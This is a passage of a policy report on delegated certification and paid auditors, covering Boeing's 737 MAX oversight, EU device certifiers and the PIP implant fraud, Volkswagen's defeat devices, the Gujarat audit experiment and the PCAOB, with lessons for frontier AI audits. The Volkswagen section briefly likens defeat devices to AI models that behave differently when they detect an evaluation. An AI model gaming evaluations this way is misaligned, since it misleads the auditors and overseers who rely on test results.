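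Boeing's procedures made it harder for designees to complain to the FAA. They had to try to resolve a concern within the unit before involving FAA specialists, and had to give the unit a summary of any technical conversation with the agency. The FAA took formal action in November 2018 over pressure at several Boeing sites. Boeing had still not fully resolved the matter when the inspector general reported in 2020, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. A later Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, noted that the FAA was still investigating.

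Boeing paid only $1.21 million to settle two cases over alleged pressure on members of its certification unit, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That was about 1% of the list price of a single 737 MAX.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions respond directly to MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the finding that the feature complies or the review of its safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt from this requirement.

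The law also requires the FAA to approve individual members of a large manufacturer's unit, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. In 2024, Congress added yearly ethics training for unit members (*49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*).

These rules would have made it much harder for Boeing to leave the low-speed MCAS out of its filings. They do less to strengthen the FAA's expertise, which an official needs in order to question the four-second assumption. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as open. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft so that it properly addresses new technology in old designs.

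The 2020 law also ordered an expert review of manufacturers' certification units and safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, drawing on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still punish unit members through pay and layoff rankings, so the unit's formal independence gave its engineers little protection.

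### What Boeing may certify again

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

The FAA, not Boeing's designees, gave this aircraft its final approval. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate at the end of production, and the FAA had issued all of them for the MAX since 2019. By then the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been, so a final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing. After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as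 airworthiness*.

An inspector general's audit also found that weaknesses in the FAA's own supervision of Boeing's factories limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

Boeing kept its ODA throughout. The FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025, and that September it began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again (FAA, 2025).

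| From | Who issues 737 MAX certificates | Who issues 787 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
| 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors worked in alternating weeks, so their findings could be compared. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have found fewer problems. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that the findings were comparable and returned the task to Boeing. This is better evidence than a promise to improve, but Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may become less strict now that the comparison has ended. The comparison also could not reveal defects that both groups missed, such as bolts hidden behind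 a wall.

An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft. MCAS was a design flaw, and the FAA has kept more of the work of approving designs. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line.

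### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate, and flying became extraordinarily safe while they did so. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review team put the recent worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airline accidents had killed one passenger in more than ten years. This record shows that a regulator can delegate a great deal for decades without frequent disasters. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all contributed to it, so it isn't proof that delegation makes aircraft safer.

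Designees also have knowledge that the regulator would struggle to replace. They work on the aircraft every day, and the specialists in a new engine or control system are often at the company that built it. To replace that knowledge, the FAA would have to hire these specialists away from the manufacturers and keep their skills current.

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing that replacing designees altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. This is the agency's own estimate for an extreme option, and the FAA could have kept the MCAS safety assessment in-house with far fewer people. Even so, it is now moving further towards company units. An FAA order in late 2025 favoured them over individual designees because they take less effort to manage, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

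A regulator that keeps routine tasks can also leave its inspectors less time for more useful ones. The FAA gave this as a reason for letting Boeing issue final certificates again, since FAA inspectors could then spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. An inspector on the factory floor would have had a better chance of noticing that the door plug had no bolts than one who signed the certificate after the cabin wall was in place.

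## What happens when the manufacturer chooses an outside certifier?

Boeing's designees work for the company whose aircraft they approve. The European Union instead relies on outside certifiers for medical devices, but the manufacturer chooses and pays them.

### One certificate for the whole EU market

A manufacturer that wants to sell a medical device in the EU must put a CE mark on it. It can do this on its own responsibility for most of the lowest-risk products, but riskier ones first need a certificate from one of the notified bodies that member states designate. In December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

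The certifier audits the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking its products. It also reviews technical files, more thoroughly for riskier devices. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and the manufacturer can sell the device in every member state. Public authorities in Europe supervise the certifiers and can take unsafe products off the market, but unlike the FDA, they do not clear most devices themselves.

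A French manufacturer can therefore hire a German certifier and sell in Spain. Spanish patients depend on a certifier that their government neither chose nor supervises.

Letting manufacturers choose their certifier gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Suppose one certifier would demand a new clinical study that takes a year and costs €2 million, while another would accept the existing data. Both certificates lead to the same CE mark, so patients and doctors cannot tell which one the manufacturer got. Unless the manufacturer expects the study to reveal something it needs to know, it has good reason to pick the second certifier, and the first loses a client. A lenient certifier risks its reputation and its designation, but it collects its fee now, while a faulty implant may take years to hurt anyone.

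It is hard to tell how often certifiers give in to this pressure. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, with flaws like those of a model already recalled, and found a certifier willing to approve it. The sting showed that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how the average certifier behaves.

Researchers also struggled to judge the certifiers, because they could not see the certifiers' work. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, used Austrian insurance assessments as a stand-in because none of the clinical data that notified bodies had reviewed was available. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a study of British recalls and alerts in which researchers asked manufacturers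 for details, including which body had approved the device, and only 4 of 192 answered. Without the certifiers' names, outsiders could not tell whether some certifiers passed more dangerous devices than others.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. These terms would be easier to enforce if the regulator also knew which auditors a developer had approached and rejected.

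### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that went to some 300,000 women, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. The implants carried a CE mark, and the certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

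PIP had hired TÜV to audit its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine PIP's business records or have finished implants tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before these visits, and that about ten days' notice made this easy.

An auditor could have detected PIP's fraud by comparing the amount of approved gel it bought with the number of implants it sold, because making a given number of implants takes a predictable amount of gel. An audit of written procedures would not reveal the fraud, because PIP's procedures described the approved gel.

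Patients' injuries led to the discovery. Doctors began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, according to the medical study *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*. In March 2010 the French medicines regulator inspected the factory, found the industrial silicone and suspended the implants. PIP became insolvent, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

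Public inspection did not guarantee earlier discovery of the fraud. FDA inspectors visited the same factory in 2000 and found serious failings in how PIP made its saline-filled implants. Their findings did not lead European authorities to the silicone fraud, which continued for most of the following decade.

### What a certifier owes to patients

With PIP insolvent, many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sought €40,000 in the German courts. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what European law required of a certifier.

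In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the rules then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines whether they can claim damages from a certifier that fails in this role.

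In their analysis of the case, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain that the court left the question of direct liability to national judges. DW went too far in reporting that the court had found TÜV not responsible.

The courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV had grounds for suspicion. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. In another case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in January 2017 to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, a total of €60 million.

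Under the EU court's rule, a certifier must investigate further once it has evidence of a problem, so one that never looks at the manufacturer's business records is less likely to trigger that duty. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring certain checks even when no one suspects a problem.

Liability can also discourage leniency, because a certifier that may have to compensate patients has more to lose than one client's fee. But the PIP litigation took so long that a certifier's managers could reasonably expect to retire before their firm had to pay any compensation. Courts also need to establish what a careful certifier would have done, which is easier for checking invoices than for a new kind of test on which experts disagree.

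### Were devices approved first in Europe less safe?

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) compared the safety of devices under the European and American systems. They identified 309 new devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of these devices, 245 were cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological.

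| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

Some devices had been on the market longer than others, so the researchers also compared how quickly problems appeared, adjusting for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size. At any given time after approval, a device approved first in the EU was nearly three times as likely to have its first alert or recall as one approved first in the US (hazard ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size is not, partly because only 11 of the devices approved first in the US had problems. NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* reports that the rate of recalls alone was 4.6 times as high for devices approved first in the EU.

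Europe required less evidence than the US, in addition to using private certifiers. A high-risk device needed clinical trials showing reasonable safety and effectiveness in the US. In Europe it had to perform as intended and be likely to be safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical testing. A public agency applying the European standard might have approved the same devices.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that introducing devices earlier also makes harm more likely. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, among devices approved in both the EU and the US, the typical gap between approvals was one month for those that took the FDA's lighter 510(k) route and 36.3 months for those that needed a new full approval. Europeans therefore often received the riskiest products about three years earlier in the products' development, when manufacturers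 had had less time to fix faults.

The two groups also differ in which devices they contain. Of the 232 devices in the European group, 103 had no US approval. Some manufacturers may have stayed out of the US because their device was disappointing or had already caused trouble. Every device in the sample had a CE mark, so a product that failed in the US before its maker applied in Europe would be missing from the American group. Both effects would make the European system look worse.

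MedTech Europe's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), an industry-funded study prepared by the Boston Consulting Group, had reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting the same number of serious recalls in Europe and the US. Equal numbers are weak evidence of equal safety, because they also depend on how many devices are on sale and how reliably each system detects and publishes problems. Hwang and colleagues followed individual devices, so their finding that devices approved first in Europe had more safety problems is stronger evidence. To isolate the effect of the certifier, researchers would need to compare similar devices judged by the same standard, some by private certifiers and others by a public agency.

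### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

After PIP, the EU tightened its supervision of certifiers, first through interim measures in 2013 and then through the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Before a member state can designate a certifier, a joint team with experts from the Commission and other member states must now also assess the applicant, which makes it harder for one country to host a lax certifier.

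Several of the new checks would have caused PIP serious difficulty. Certifiers must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products. For the highest-risk devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another certifier refused.

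The joint assessments took a long time, and only about 20 certifiers had their new designations when the regulation took effect. Manufacturers needed new certificates for both existing and new products, and the rules required more clinical evidence. To keep devices available in hospitals, the EU let many products stay on sale under their old certificates, and it has extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Some devices may therefore still be sold under old certificates 18 years after the PIP fraud came to light.

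A shortage of certifiers can make leniency less tempting, since a certifier with a long waiting list does not need to please any particular client. But it also pressures governments to relax the rules. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the main challenges for their own proposal is increasing the number of AI auditors quickly without lowering quality. A law that required audits of frontier models before there were enough competent auditors could lead to the same kind of extensions.

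The Commission's evaluation found that the regulation had improved safety and transparency, but often at disproportionate cost. It also found that certifiers still applied the rules differently, which gives manufacturers a reason to shop around. According to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the evaluation also found that the framework had delayed patients' access to devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

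| | Current rules | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits to manufacturers | At least once every five years | Only when there is a specific reason |
| Routine audits of manufacturers | At least once a year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
| Certificates | Expire after at most five years | No fixed expiry, with periodic reviews |
| Supervision of certifiers | National monitoring, with a full reassessment every five years | Joint teams take part in monitoring at least every two years, with no full reassessment |
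| Certifiers' fees | Certifiers set them | The Commission may set their level and structure |

The Commission estimates the savings at more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because, it said, its simplifications had no viable alternatives.

The proposal strengthens supervision of certifiers while reducing what they have to check. Joint monitoring every two years could reduce the differences between certifiers. Common fees would limit price competition, but certifiers would still compete for clients, and manufacturers would find a lenient certifier as attractive as before.

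The change to unannounced visits is the most worrying in light of PIP. A random visit can surprise a manufacturer whom nobody suspects, but a visit "for cause" happens only after someone notices a problem. To notice problems, certifiers would need good data on injuries and failures. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, their trade group has asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that they can focus their checks on the greatest risks. Reports of ruptures could have justified a visit to PIP from 2007, but by then the company had been using industrial silicone for years.

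The EU had not adopted the reform by early December 2026. The Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

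PIP hid its silicone from auditors who announced their visits. Volkswagen similarly used software to change how its diesel cars ran during the official emissions test.

European car approval resembles the system for medical devices. A manufacturer can apply to the authority of any member state, and approval there lets it sell the car throughout the EU. The manufacturer pays a testing company, designated by that authority, to carry out or witness the tests. Until 2017 the emissions test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

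About 11 million Volkswagen cars worldwide had software that used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the journey to detect when the car was being tested. The emissions controls worked fully during tests, but the software weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. EU and US law both banned such software.

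The discovery began with outsiders who tested cars on the road. Researchers already knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, expected cars sold in the US to do better because the limits there were stricter, and it commissioned West Virginia University to check. The university's team put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 it reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

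The road tests revealed the excess pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The university could publish its measurements but could not keep new cars off the market. The California regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could, and they refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016 until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

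The Volkswagen fraud is weaker evidence against private certifiers than PIP is, because Volkswagen also deceived a government regulator. In the US, the EPA itself approved the cars, using tests run mostly by manufacturers. The main weakness was that the test was predictable and the cars could recognise it. AI models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation raise the same concern. Even an honest, independent laboratory would have recorded a good result if it had run only the official test.

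In 2017 the EU began to require a road test with portable equipment alongside the laboratory test. Traffic, weather and route vary, so software can no longer rely on a fixed pattern of speeds. The EU initially let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road and later reduced this allowance.

Under approval rules that took effect in September 2020, national authorities must test cars already on sale, with at least one check for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Manufacturers still choose where to apply for approval, but the chosen authority's decision on whether their cars comply is no longer final.

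## Do auditors report truthfully when the audited firm pays them?

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a good test of whether payment affects auditors' honesty. The test, run with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, kept the rules the same and changed only who hired, paid and checked the auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

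In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The audit system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

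The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them in the old system and put 233, chosen at random, into a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
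- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000, judged by the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had plants in the old system back-checked without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to the back-checks, the true figure was 59%.

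Most of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a plausible number than to measure.

The pattern was similar across eight air and water pollutants. These percentages follow from the researchers' estimates:

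| Readings above the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| According to the back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

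About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

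The emissions result is less certain than the honesty result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonuses came a year later, and reported pollution under the new system jumped when they started. This suggests the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise their timing.

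Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can invent the readings and still keep the money. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories would still choose whom to hire.

Back-checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same pipe with the same instruments. A second team back-checking an AI evaluation would need the same model version, tools and amount of computing power.

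### Payment and choice

Even when the fee is fixed, auditors have a reason to please clients who can go elsewhere. Car owners in New York State choose where to have their emissions tested, but the state sets the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

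Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and the station's location. Because only 7% of cars failed, this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred failures.

When a station failed a car, the owner was 11% less likely to return the following year. Most stations also did repairs, and a single car could bring in $2,200 a year, far more than the test fee. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

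This study was observational, and areas with many stations may differ in other ways from those with few. But stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, and the effect of nearby stations was stronger for cars whose tests were easier to fake. Both findings suggest that competition for customers caused the leniency.

Payment seems to matter less when someone other than the audited firm orders the audit. Many clothing and electronics brands require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company, and compared audits of the same factory under different conditions. Audits paid for by the factory or its agent reported 8% fewer violations than audits paid for by the brand,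 or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

Training made a comparable difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit. So a factory can also get a good report because an honest auditor didn't know where to look.

Nobody independently rechecked these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. The bias may be smaller than in Gujarat because the brands decided which factories to audit, and a factory that paid for its audit could not simply keep a bad report from them.

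### Enron and the 2002 reforms

Listed companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. The best-known audit failure is that of Enron, a US energy trading company that used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. In November 2001 Enron lowered its previously reported profits by $586 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

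After Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had little to gain from protecting it. The Houston partners who handled the account had much more at stake. The people who sign an audit can therefore depend financially on a client that brings in little of their firm's revenue.

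Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act bans auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software. Independent directors, not managers, must choose and oversee the auditor, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

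The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI. The PCAOB is a non-profit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, so audit firms can't reduce its funding by complaining about an inspection.

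### What PCAOB inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the auditors' files. The most serious finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. In this respect an inspection is weaker than a back-check in Gujarat, which measured the pollution again.

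The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the number of audits with such findings:

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
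| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four had a combined deficiency rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% the year before. Other auditors do worse, and the rate across all firms was 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025.

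Ernst & Young attributes its improved inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the Big Four's improvement. He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can privately contest a draft of their report. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members.

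Kramer admits that this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. The PCAOB's acting chair described better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair took office. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, so a rate near 8% is not new. But the law keeps the inspection process confidential, so investors can't find out whether the audits or the inspections changed.

### Has inspection improved audits?

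Researchers have studied this question by comparing auditors who face inspection with auditors who do not. Deficiency rates are a poor measure of truthful reporting because they depend on which audits the inspectors choose and how strict they are.

Some countries, including China, long refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after their auditors came under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

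The two studies used different methods, and both suggest that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful, though neither was a randomised experiment. They provide less evidence on how much inspection is enough, or whether a weaker PCAOB would have the same effect.

### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The board continued with a 9% smaller budget and about 5% fewer staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Its budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

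In September the new board also relaxed a standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their work, before the standard took effect. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the changes in November and that the standard applies from 15 December. The proposed changes included dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as Law360 reported in June in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

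The most important change is that the board plans to focus its inspections more on each firm's overall system of quality control and less on faults in particular audits. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, argues that this will let inspectors judge whether a firm consistently produces good audits. This makes sense if bad audits come from poor management. But TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of the breast implant maker PIP for years without noticing the industrial silicone, and the Gujarat auditors' quality systems would probably have looked sound too. If inspectors stopped examining individual audits, they would lose their best evidence of whether a firm's system works.

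The PCAOB has not retreated everywhere. In November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

### Remedies and their costs

The consulting fees Enron paid its auditor made it popular to ban auditors from doing other work for the companies they audit, but the evidence for a ban is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditor. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. A ban makes most sense where the other work is worth far more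 than the audit, as with repairs at New York's test stations. But it forces clients to hire a second firm that knows less about their business, and the auditor still wants to keep the audit fee.

**Rotation.** Three former SEC chairs supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only a change of partner. The EU generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions. In the factory audits, teams with a member who had been there before reported 4% fewer violations, which gives modest support for sending new people. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next auditor also had to please the factory. New auditors can also miss things. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that accounting fraud was more common in the first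 three years of an auditor's work for a client.

Like device certifiers, auditors have more to lose if they can be sued. But Andersen could already be sued and prosecuted, and it still approved Enron's accounts. Very large penalties can also be hard to impose when there are few auditors. After Andersen's collapse left four large firms, prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters and in 2005 settled for $456 million without putting the firm on trial. Many observers thought prosecutors settled because they feared losing another auditor.

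**Public inspection reports.** The research on the PCAOB is reasonably good evidence for inspecting auditors, but weaker evidence for publishing the results. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found little sign that companies used the early reports to judge an auditor's quality. The reports do not name the companies whose audits were faulty, and criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Inspection also works only if auditors don't know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Besides the expense, the main drawback of this approach is that it depends on a public body that a new government can weaken.

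Paying auditors from a central fund prevents a client from withholding the fee after a bad report. The evidence for pooled payment comes from Gujarat, where it was one part of a package of reforms. New York's fixed prices show that setting the fee does little if customers can still choose their inspector. Someone also has to raise the money, perhaps through a levy like the PCAOB's, and decide what each audit should cost. Setting the fee was fairly easy in Gujarat because auditors measured the same pollutants at similar plants. A flat fee for more varied work would overpay some auditors and encourage others to do less than the audit requires.

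**Random assignment** does the most to remove auditors' reason to be lenient, because a client can't reward an auditor by rehiring it. Here too, the only experimental evidence is the Gujarat package. The drawback is that a company may get an auditor that has to learn its business from scratch, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in complicated fields such as company accounts. Auditors also lose some of the reward for a good reputation if nobody can choose them, which makes back-checks and accuracy bonuses more important.

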